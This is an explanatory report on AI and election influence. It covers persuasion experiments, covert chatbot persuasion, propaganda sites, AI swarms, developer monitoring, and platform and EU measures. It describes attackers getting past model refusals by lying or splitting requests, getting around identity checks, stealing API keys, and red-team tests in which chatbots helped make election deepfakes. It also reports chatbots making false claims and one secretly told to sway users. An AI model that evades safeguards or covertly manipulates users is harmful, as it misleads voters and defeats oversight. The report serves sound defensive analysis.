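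A chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). Before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a similar test on legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts had an effect of more than 10 points, and that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. People probably moved less on Trump and Harris than on psychedelics because they had firmer views on the candidates.

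Few people changed how they planned to vote. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes a senior author, David Rand, as saying that about one in 25 Americans and one in 10 Canadians and Poles reported a different voting intention after the chat. Those shifts are still large for a political campaign, since Vargiu and Nai estimate that advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But people reported their intentions minutes after the conversation and may have voted differently, which researchers can't check because ballots are secret.

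### Why facts persuade, including false ones

In the Science experiments, the models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Models given that instruction moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values worked less well. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Lin's team also found that their chatbots became far less persuasive when they weren't allowed to use facts.

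The facts were often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. On a sample, the model's ratings had closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Rand's explanation, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, is that a chatbot that has to give very many facts will "run out of good ones".

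When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Honest campaigners therefore don't seem to be at a disadvantage, at least as long as they have enough true and relevant facts to use. In Lin's experiments, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

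The volume of claims also seems to explain why AI can out-persuade skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses. The AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

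Coaching made little difference, even though the debaters could see what the AI would have said in their place. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. This is a reason to doubt that the results apply to most of the propaganda investigators have found, such as one-line comments from fake accounts on X, which are too short to hold that many claims.

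People in these conversations were about as likely to think their partner had lied when few of the claims were false as when many were.

The same study has the longest follow-up. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Tailoring the message

The experiments give little support for the common worry that AI will use personal data to find the argument that works best on each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models what the participant thought and why, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. On average, this tailoring added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

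*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which highly customised messages worked no better than a single basic argument. That study also found no advantage for longer conversations, whereas in the *Science* experiments a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The benefit of conversation is therefore less certain than the finding about tailoring, on which both studies agree.

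These experiments tested tailored arguments, which are only one use for personal data. A campaign may gain more from knowing whom to contact than from tailoring its arguments. Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that American campaigns use bots to text with thousands of voters at once and record what each voter wants. A campaign could use that record to find supporters who need a reminder to vote.

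Training had a larger effect than tailoring messages. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had another model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. The method needs thousands of earlier conversations as training data, but someone who has them wouldn't need a leading model.

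### Getting people to act

A voter who has changed their mind still has to act on it to affect the result. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, after talking to an AI model. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In the first experiment, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a control group that chatted about something neutral. In the second, it was 19.7 points higher.

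The approaches that changed the most opinions differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It also increased signatures, but by less than any of the other seven approaches. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

This suggests that a campaign might do better to use AI to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents. Signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, though, and the participants were paid to take part in the study. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports that ordinary text messages raised turnout in the 2018 US midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points, which is a more realistic benchmark.

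### A persuasive chatbot in everyday use

In all the experiments so far, the researchers made sure a political conversation took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when that conversation has to arise on its own. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks.

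After four weeks, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. A control group used the same chatbot without this instruction. So did a third group, but at the end of the next eight weeks it had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

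The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

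The main problem was that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations with the people it was supposed to persuade, and 40% of those people never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among people who did get the message, the estimated effect was only about twice as large, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a whole conversation.

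Participants who used the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated the ordinary one, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

Basic income should have been an easy subject for persuasion, because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up in conversations about jobs and money. Elections come up less often. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included requests for advice on how to vote.

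### What a propaganda site gained from AI

Only a few studies have examined persuasion in a real influence operation. The most useful is *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025), which examines DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian operation. Until September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles from other sites almost word for word. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant, and sometimes published the model's notes about its instructions by mistake.

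The researchers compared articles from before and after the change. With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. The AI-written articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

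AI therefore let the operators produce more text without making it less convincing. The study can't rule out that the operators changed other things at the same time, and it didn't measure whether the extra articles brought in more readers.

DC Weekly also published more than a dozen invented stories, including one that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress repeated that story. Wack and colleagues think the site's routine AI-written articles served mainly to make it look like a working newspaper to people who followed a link to a hoax. If so, AI-written articles can help a propaganda site succeed even if hardly anyone reads them.

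### Could AI personas fake a majority?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about groups of AI agents than about one chatbot persuading one person, the case discussed so far. Their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in January 2026, describes a "swarm" of agents that keep stable identities, remember past conversations, coordinate with each other and adjust to how people respond. One operator might control thousands of agents.

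The argument depends on people treating each other's opinions as evidence. If 20 strangers independently recommend a restaurant, it is probably good. If one person wrote all 20 recommendations, they are worth no more than one, but a reader who doesn't know this will give them too much weight. People are also more likely to believe a claim they have seen many times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that older campaigns exploited this by posting the same text from many accounts. The identical text made those campaigns easy to spot, but AI can word every post differently.

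Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend partly on how platforms are designed. They also note that during Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the cost and slow pace of human work held such campaigns back, and that AI could remove those limits. But posting more, or faster, wouldn't necessarily have reached the other 99% of users.

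Many of the operations exposed since then, including LKM Company's network of news sites and the Chinese police's campaigns against dissidents, have also struggled to reach real people. Fake accounts can't create an impression of consensus if only other fake accounts see their posts.

These operations were fairly crude, however, and a good swarm would be harder to find. A University of Zurich experiment showed that AI accounts can join a real community. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, many tailored to the user's apparent age, gender, ethnicity or politics. But people on that forum want to argue with strangers, so the accounts didn't have to find an audience, and they weren't trying to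 look like a majority.

Some of the same researchers have since built a simulated social network for studying swarms, which Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *IO Factory*. Simulations can help investigators learn what to look for, but they can't establish how real people would react, because the users are simulated too.

The argument is most convincing for small groups. Ten personas would go unnoticed in a national debate but could look like a majority in a neighbourhood group with 15 active members. Abuse from 50 accounts also looks like the work of many people to the dissident who receives it, even if nobody else sees it.

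### From the laboratory to an electorate

An invented example shows why large effects in experiments can shrink to small ones in an election. Suppose a campaign sends a text message to 1,000,000 voters, inviting them to chat with an AI model about a candidate. This is close to the business of Convos, a company described in KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. If 2% of the voters have the conversation, 3 in every 100 of those change their view because of it, and a third of the changes last until election day, the result is:

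1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 1/3 = 200

The 3 in 100 is already generous if it comes from an average shift of 3 points on a rating scale, since many people can move 3 points without changing sides. The other numbers are guesses, so it is worth seeing what happens when they change one at a time:

| Change to the example | People whose view has changed on election day |
| --- | --- |
| None | 200 |
| 10 in 100 change their view instead of 3 | About 670 |
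| The conversation takes place just before the vote, so nothing fades | 600 |
| 20% have the conversation instead of 2% | 2,000 |
| 0.1% have the conversation | 10 |
| The message reaches 10,000 people instead of 1,000,000 | 2 |

The assumption that matters most is the number of people who have the conversation. Doubling any of the numbers doubles the result, but this one could be hundreds of times higher or lower. Better timing can at most triple the result, and a more persuasive model might multiply it several times. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about online content in general, because some posts reach a hundred times as many people as a typical one but hardly any are a hundred times as persuasive.

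In the example, the campaign changes the view of 0.02% of the people it reaches. If they all switch from one candidate to the other, each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one. A change this small could decide only an almost tied election. George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Two hundred switches would have reduced his lead to 137. To reverse the result, the campaign would have had to reach about 1.35 million Florida voters, assuming that Bush's side ran no similar campaign.

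A plain text reminder to vote might do more, because it can work on people who never reply. If the 2018 figure for text messages applied, a million texts would bring out about 2,500 additional voters. The campaign would need to send them to its own supporters and could do so without AI.

The calculation is different for a company that owns a popular chatbot, because its users are already talking to it. If the covert experiment's 1-point estimate were correct, secretly instructing a chatbot with a million regular users would change about 10,000 votes, 50 times as many as in the example. The true number could be zero, and the experiment's participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. But a very small effect on all of a chatbot's users can change more votes than a large effect on the few people who agree to a political conversation.

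## What can AI developers detect and stop?

AI developers can catch people who misuse models that run on the developers' own computers, sometimes before those people do any damage. Developers can block a request, close an account and warn the victim. They can't track an attacker who switches to another company's model, and if the attacker is using a stolen account, they may not know whom to ban.

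### How monitoring works

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can get round this by lying about what they are doing, as GTG-1002 did. Developers therefore also use classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic adds probes, which check the model's internal activity for similar signs. According to Guru and colleagues, software on Anthropic's most capable models immediately blocks some requests, such as requests for help developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Anthropic's human investigators can also review an account's activity over time and compare it with evidence from elsewhere.

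Software can't make every decision, because even an accurate classifier can flag more innocent people than attackers. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 10 million users are attackers, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. If the company banned everyone flagged, it would ban about 11 innocent people for every attacker.

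Suppose the company adds a second check that looks at several weeks of behaviour. It also catches 90% of the attackers on the list and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent people. That leaves 810 attackers and about 100 innocent people on the list, but the two checks together miss 190 attackers. The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Both checks may flag a penetration tester, for example, because the work looks like an intrusion.

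OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a meaningful share of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, correcting code or building a website, that may be innocent or part of an attack. In one group of Korean-language accounts, some users were adapting browser extensions for Apple's app store and setting up private network connections, as an ordinary programmer might. But many of the accounts were active in the same narrow periods, and their activity overlapped with a hacking campaign against diplomatic missions in South Korea that the security company Trellix had described. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour like these instead of judging single requests.

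Attackers have adapted to refusals by splitting their requests into smaller ones. When ChatGPT refused to write malware for a Russian-speaking malware developer, the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably put them together elsewhere. Each answer in such a case can follow the rules, so an AI developer that checks answers only one at a time will miss the misuse.

Once investigators are confident, the company closes the accounts and tries to recognise the same people if they come back. After removing the Russian operator in Bangui, Anthropic built automated detection based on the operation's behaviour. In the ShinyHunters case, it also contacted authorities, other companies and the victims. Those warnings may do more good than the ban, because an intruder who loses access to Claude may still have working passwords, which the victim can cancel.

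### Privacy, research and identity checks

Investigators can learn a great deal about a user. Anthropic learned about the studies, internship and job search of members of GTG-10007, a hacking group running an espionage operation. The company could learn just as much about an innocent user whose account looked suspicious.

Some warning signs of misuse are also common among people with good reasons to hide. Anthropic found propagandists using foreign phone numbers and services that disguise a user's location. A dissident might do the same to avoid the police. If the company mistakes a dissident for a propagandist, the dissident may lose an account, and could suffer much more if the company passes personal details to a government. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves a lot to its own judgement.

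Security research is hard to separate from crime because defenders need to know whether an attack would work. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic uses its Cyber Verification Program to handle riskier requests that both attackers and defenders might make, so that approved defenders can keep using its models in their work. Checking users' identities makes it harder for attackers to pose as a security company's staff, as GTG-1002 did. It also burdens independent researchers and students, who may have no employer to vouch for them.

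Verifying a user's identity doesn't show that the user has good intentions. The GTG-10007 member with the internship had experience in the security industry. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have received rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Someone with that record might look like a respectable researcher.

Criminals can also get past an identity check by tricking someone else into completing it. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking extortionist, led people to imitation websites that passed their details on to a genuine identity check. Once the victims had completed the check, the criminal took over the approved session. Anthropic describes this as part of the criminal's wider fraud and doesn't report that it worked against an AI developer's programme. But Anthropic does report that groups have tried to reach restricted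 models through AI suppliers, evaluators and trusted access programmes.

GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get into an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

### Stolen access keys

A thief who steals a company's API key for an AI model can sell the key or use it to run attacks at the company's expense and in its name.

Criminals collect these keys on a large scale. A ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords that programmers had left inside. In another of the group's intrusions, the attackers found a victim's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

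If the developer notices the theft and cancels the key, the customer's product may stop working while the thief moves on to the next key. The activist who attacked European political parties had software that switched keys automatically. Investigators who start from the developer's records will find the customer first, and may have no details of the thief.

Cancelling a key may not even lock the thief out of that customer's account. Some criminals offered cheap access to AI models through a website, then persuaded visitors to install software that stole their login details. The software stayed on the victim's computer, so when the victim reset a stolen account, it collected the new login too. One group, GTG-50021, sold customers access to Claude but secretly connected them to a different model. It also stole their real Anthropic accounts to supply other resellers.

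Developers can look for sudden changes in how a customer uses the model. If a shop's customer-service chatbot starts analysing computer networks at night, somebody has probably stolen the shop's API key. Such a change is harder to see at a software company whose employees use Claude for programming all day.

A single theft can also give an attacker access to several developers' models. A criminal known as GTG-50020 manipulated an AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its keys, including keys for more than one developer. The criminal then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

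### When attackers use another model

When an AI company bans people, they can often use another company's model. In 2024 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts of an influence operation it called A2Z. The next year Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI linked to the same people. They may have moved to Anthropic's Claude after the ban or used both models from the start, but either way the ban probably didn't stop them.

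The Russian operation Stop News returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI had exposed it, and asked for prompts, apparently for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could read the prompts but had no record of the finished videos. Chinese-speaking hackers also asked ChatGPT how they might automate more of their work with DeepSeek, and OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they went ahead.

Developers lose most of their control over an open-weight model once they release it. Before release, they can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain their own copies to remove the refusals. Developers have no record of what users ask, no accounts to close and no way to recall the copies. Honest researchers' requests stay private too, which is one reason they like these models.

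Large open-weight models need expensive computers, so many people pay a company to run one for them. That company could monitor its customers much as OpenAI does. ARTEX users often chose DeepSeek's models partly because the models had no visible safeguards. If they used an online service, its operator chose not to monitor them and could start doing so.

Some people who rely on an open-weight model still use a leading model for difficult problems. That is how OpenAI learned about the Chinese surveillance tool that apparently ran on Llama. Developers will probably make fewer discoveries like this as open-weight models improve.

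A ban can still interrupt an attack. GTG-20006 had agents that rebuilt its malware whenever security software recognised it. Without access to a model, the group would have had to do that work by hand until it connected another one. Defenders gain time only until the group finds a replacement, which is easier with software like ARTEX that works with many models.

### The Brennan Center's tests

Outsiders can't easily test a company's monitoring, but they can test how its chatbot responds to requests. The Brennan Center did this with six popular chatbots between February and August 2026. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, the researchers took false claims about subjects such as rigged voting machines from the profiles and posts of election deniers, put them to the chatbots, and kept pressing when the chatbots disagreed.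 All six rejected the conspiracy theories every time.

The chatbots were less reliable on details. Half of their responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had a factual error. One response from Claude, for instance, was right that bribing one election worker couldn't rig an election, but wrong that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down, so the bad citations were not entirely due to the chatbots.

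Other tests support the main finding. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), no model affirmed misleading claims in English more than 4% of the time, but Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedged answers to 22% of these claims and Gemini to 18%. When NPR asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled, all of them corrected the false premise.

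Norden warned that chatbots may not always reject election conspiracy theories as firmly as they do now. If they continue to, he thinks it will be partly because the same themes return at every election. Accusations against individual candidates are more likely to be new, and Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated the one against James Talarico the day after it appeared.

The chatbots made false evidence much more readily than they endorsed false claims. All of them gave the researchers advice on making fakes convincing. Most refused to write 100 prompts for fake election material, but Grok wrote them, and every tool the researchers then tried produced some convincing results. One showed a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box, and another was a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

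Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the image tests in October and found real safety improvements at only one of the six companies. Ahmed describes what had changed at three of them:

| Tool | Earlier tests | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes; its fast version removed a "fictional" label on request | Made cartoons; its slower version refused to make the same memo |
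| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | Left the visible watermark out |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on postal voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

The title "more willing than ever" describes Meta AI best. ChatGPT became stricter, and Gemini's change made its fakes harder to recognise, which is a different problem from willingness.

People can also easily get around one company's safeguard by using another company's tool. The researchers asked Runway, an AI image and video generator, to show someone tampering with postal ballots, but it drew ordinary letters instead of ballots. They then gave the picture to Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots.

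The tests don't measure how often people make such images, and a fake image still has to reach an audience to have any effect. But a propagandist needs only one tool that will make the images, so a company with strict safeguards can do little to prevent them while other companies' safeguards are lax.

Most of the chatbots also failed to recognise AI-made media, including images they had generated themselves. Sometimes they said a real person had taken the picture. NewsGuard found the same weakness with videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Of 40 fake videos without the visible watermark, Grok missed 38, ChatGPT, which OpenAI also makes, missed 37, and Gemini missed 31.

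Chatbots could get better at spotting AI-generated media by checking for provenance marks, which are labels or hidden data that record how a piece of media was made. A Californian law has required AI companies to include such data in the images their tools generate since August 2026. Two months later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots weren't checking for it. Norden said Gemini was the exception. It had become better at identifying AI images, and when it found no mark, it told users to look for other evidence. But each company can use marks that its competitors' tools can't read.

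### How far to trust threat reports

Critics say that outsiders can't check AI companies' threat reports and that the reports serve the companies that publish them. Both complaints are fair. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for GTG-1002. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them. That estimate makes the product look good, and only OpenAI has the records to check it.

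AI companies can benefit from playing down a threat or from exaggerating it. OpenAI reassures customers and lawmakers when it says that its models gave hackers no new abilities. Anthropic makes Claude sound powerful when it says that AI lets one person do a team's work. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that every company's reports are skewed in the same direction.

A company's report that it found no misuse is especially hard to judge. Anthropic says none of the misuse cases in its September report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The stronger safeguards on those models may be working, or the people who got past them may have been better at avoiding detection.

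Outside evidence makes some reports much more believable. All Eyes on Wagner, which had tipped off Anthropic about the Bangui operation, independently confirmed who was involved. In one of OpenAI's cases, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages. The security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already described the hackers' activity, so OpenAI's records weren't the only evidence against them.

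This kind of support usually confirms who the attackers were and what they did to their victims, but it is weaker evidence of how much AI helped them. In the Korean-language case, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware that Trellix described, and it didn't formally attribute the accounts to North Korea. OpenAI was right to be cautious, but it also has an interest in reporting that its product didn't make the malware.

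An independent auditor with access to a developer's records could settle some of these questions. For GTG-1002, the auditor could recalculate the AI's 80 to 90% share of the work and count how often people stepped in. The auditor could also read a random sample of banned accounts to estimate how many innocent people the developer had banned, a figure that threat reports don't include.

Estimating how many attackers the company had missed would be much harder. In the invented example, the classifier missed 100 attackers among 10 million users, so an auditor would have to read about 100,000 unflagged accounts to find one. That would be slow and would seriously invade users' privacy.

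An auditor could better test a company's monitoring, without reading real customers' conversations, by hiring testers to imitate attackers without the monitoring team's knowledge and counting how many the team catches. If it caught 15 of 50, the company would have good reason to doubt its monitoring. The result would depend on how closely the testers imitated real attackers, including those who use stolen keys or divide their work between models. The auditor would still need evidence from victims and social media platforms to find out what real attackers did with the output.

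## What can platforms and content laws do about AI-made propaganda?

Social media platforms can remove fake accounts, sometimes before a campaign reaches many people. Labels on AI-made material are less dependable, because platforms fail to label much of it and people who see a label may be persuaded anyway. American courts have blocked several of the stricter laws against election deepfakes, and the EU's requirement to mark AI-made material took full effect only in December 2026.

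Some of these measures deal with deceptive content, such as a fake video of a candidate, and others with deceptive behaviour, such as one person posing as 50. The difference matters more now that AI text looks ordinary. A comment about high electricity bills may well be true, and it reads the same whether it comes from an annoyed American or from an operator in China using ChatGPT. The comment alone gives a platform no reason to remove it, but the platform's login records may show that one person runs 50 accounts.

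### Removing fake accounts

Meta calls deception by a network of accounts "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" and removes the whole network, even if every post is true. Investigators can compare the accounts' devices, internet addresses, creation dates and posting times.

Timing alone can suggest that one person runs several accounts. Suppose two strangers each post once a day at a random minute. The chance that they post within three minutes of each other is about 6 in 1,440, or 1 in 240, so it should happen about once every eight months. If it happens every day for a week, either something prompts them both, such as a television programme, or the same person runs both accounts. AI can give each account its own writing style, but the operator still has to arrange separate devices, connections and routines.

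In early 2025 Meta removed a network of 658 Facebook accounts that posted about news and elections in Romania. The operators had hidden their location and created accounts for their fake personas on other platforms. Most of the network's comments got no response from real users. That is a good result for a takedown, but Meta itself reported it, and nobody knows how many similar networks the company missed.

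Platforms sometimes act only after outsiders complain. In October 2025, TikTok removed almost 200 accounts after Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, contacted the company. The same month, YouTube removed 13 channels after Indicator identified 55 false or misleading videos about police officers getting their comeuppance. The videos already had hundreds of millions of views, though they weren't necessarily political propaganda.

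Automation can be another clue. The research group AI Forensics found that accounts specialising in automated AI content had posted more than 80% of the AI imagery in its sample of TikTok search results. But an account can publish AI cartoons without misleading anyone about who runs it. Genuine users also coordinate, as when a trade union asks its members to post the same message on the same morning. Investigators therefore need evidence both that the accounts are fake and that they act together.

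Takedowns work less well when real people post the propaganda. The pro-Russian network in Moldova, for example, promised to pay its participants, who could use their own accounts. Platforms also can't remove outlets they don't host, such as a radio station in Bangui.

### Provenance marks

One type of provenance mark is a signed record. The AI tool or camera attaches a description of the file's origin and signs it with a cryptographic key. If someone changes the file later, the signature no longer matches. The best-known standard for these records is Content Credentials, from an industry group called C2PA.

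The other type is an invisible watermark. Google's SynthID, for example, changes an image's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but Google's software can detect. Unlike a signed record, a watermark usually survives a screenshot, though heavy editing can destroy it.

Platforms also overlook marks that are present. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, describes how Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's AI tool while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. Meta had recorded the pictures' origin in a part of the file the other platforms apparently weren't checking.

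A propagandist can avoid the whole system by using an open-weight model that adds no marks. Text is even harder to mark, because words copied from a chatbot carry no file record. A developer can make a model slightly favour certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern. But rewriting or translating the text weakens the pattern, and a one-line comment is too short to show it.

Signed records may be more useful for defending real pictures than for exposing fake ones. A photographer whose camera digitally signs its files has good evidence against a politician who claims that the crowd in a photo was generated by AI. Most genuine photographs still have no such record, so a missing record does not suggest that a picture is fake.

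### Labels that people can see

Platforms use these marks to decide which posts to label. To find out how often they do, Indicator posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such material. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives the results from March 2026:

| Platform | Share of AI-made posts labelled |
| --- | --- |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% |
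| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images |

In the first audit, in October 2025, the same five platforms labelled only 169 of Indicator's 516 posts. All except Instagram had improved by March. But this was an easy test, because the material came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all take part in industry efforts to mark AI content. Propagandists can choose a tool that doesn't mark its output, so platforms probably label a smaller share of AI-made propaganda.

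TikTok says it has labelled more than three billion videos, according to Make Influence's *Content Credentials*. Nobody can tell whether that is a high proportion without knowing how many AI-made videos people have uploaded.

Experiments suggest that AI labels affect how much people trust a headline more than they affect how persuasive an argument is. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was only about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

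Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written the text, some were told that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds. This makes sense, because readers can judge an argument for themselves but have to take a headline largely on trust.

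Warning people that a video is fake does not always stop it from influencing them. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some participants who were warned that the video was fake, and believed the warning, still let the confession influence their judgement of the person's guilt.

Labelling only some AI-made fakes may also make the others look real. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried fact-checking warnings, people considered the unmarked ones more accurate.

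### Notes written by users

On X, users can propose a note that corrects a post or adds context. Other users rate the note, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. Meta introduced a similar system in the United States in 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme there.

User-written notes reduce the sharing of a post, but they usually appear too late to reduce it much. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues studied about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes. After a note appeared, a post got 46% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's lifetime, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. The fake video about James Talarico, for example, spread widely within a day.

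The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that X had left unpublished more than 90% of the 1.76 million Community Notes that users wrote up to March 2025. Some of those notes were surely poor or unnecessary. But X publishes a note only when users who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful, and they agree least about accusations against a candidate shortly before an election.

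X has allowed AI programs to draft Community Notes since July 2025, which speeds up writing notes but not rating them. A well-run network of AI accounts could also pretend to disagree for months and then approve the same misleading note, so this system, too, depends on the platform finding fake accounts.

### The EU's duties on platforms and AI companies

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services pose, including risks to elections, and take reasonable steps to prevent harm. They must also keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to public data. The law leaves them considerable freedom to choose their methods.

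In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. It didn't have to decide whether any post was true. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, explains that X broke its obligations by falling short on its advertising archive and researchers' access, and by selling the blue tick, which looked like proof of identity, to anyone who paid. UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), from Poland's communications regulator, notes that selling the tick this way increased the risk of impersonation.

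Republicans in Congress have accused the EU of using the DSA to censor Americans. This complaint doesn't fit the blue tick well, because the tick was a misleading statement by X itself. It applies better to the duty to reduce risks, since a company that fears a fine may remove lawful posts. Outsiders can't easily check how the Commission distinguishes reducing risks from suppressing lawful speech, because it keeps its evidence confidential. In *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, Fabbri (2026) could examine the X decision only because a Republican-led US House committee had released it.

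Enforcement is also slow. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023. It accepted X's corrective measures in July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). Many influence campaigns have started and ended in less time, so although the DSA can improve conditions on a platform, it can't stop a hoax two weeks before a vote.

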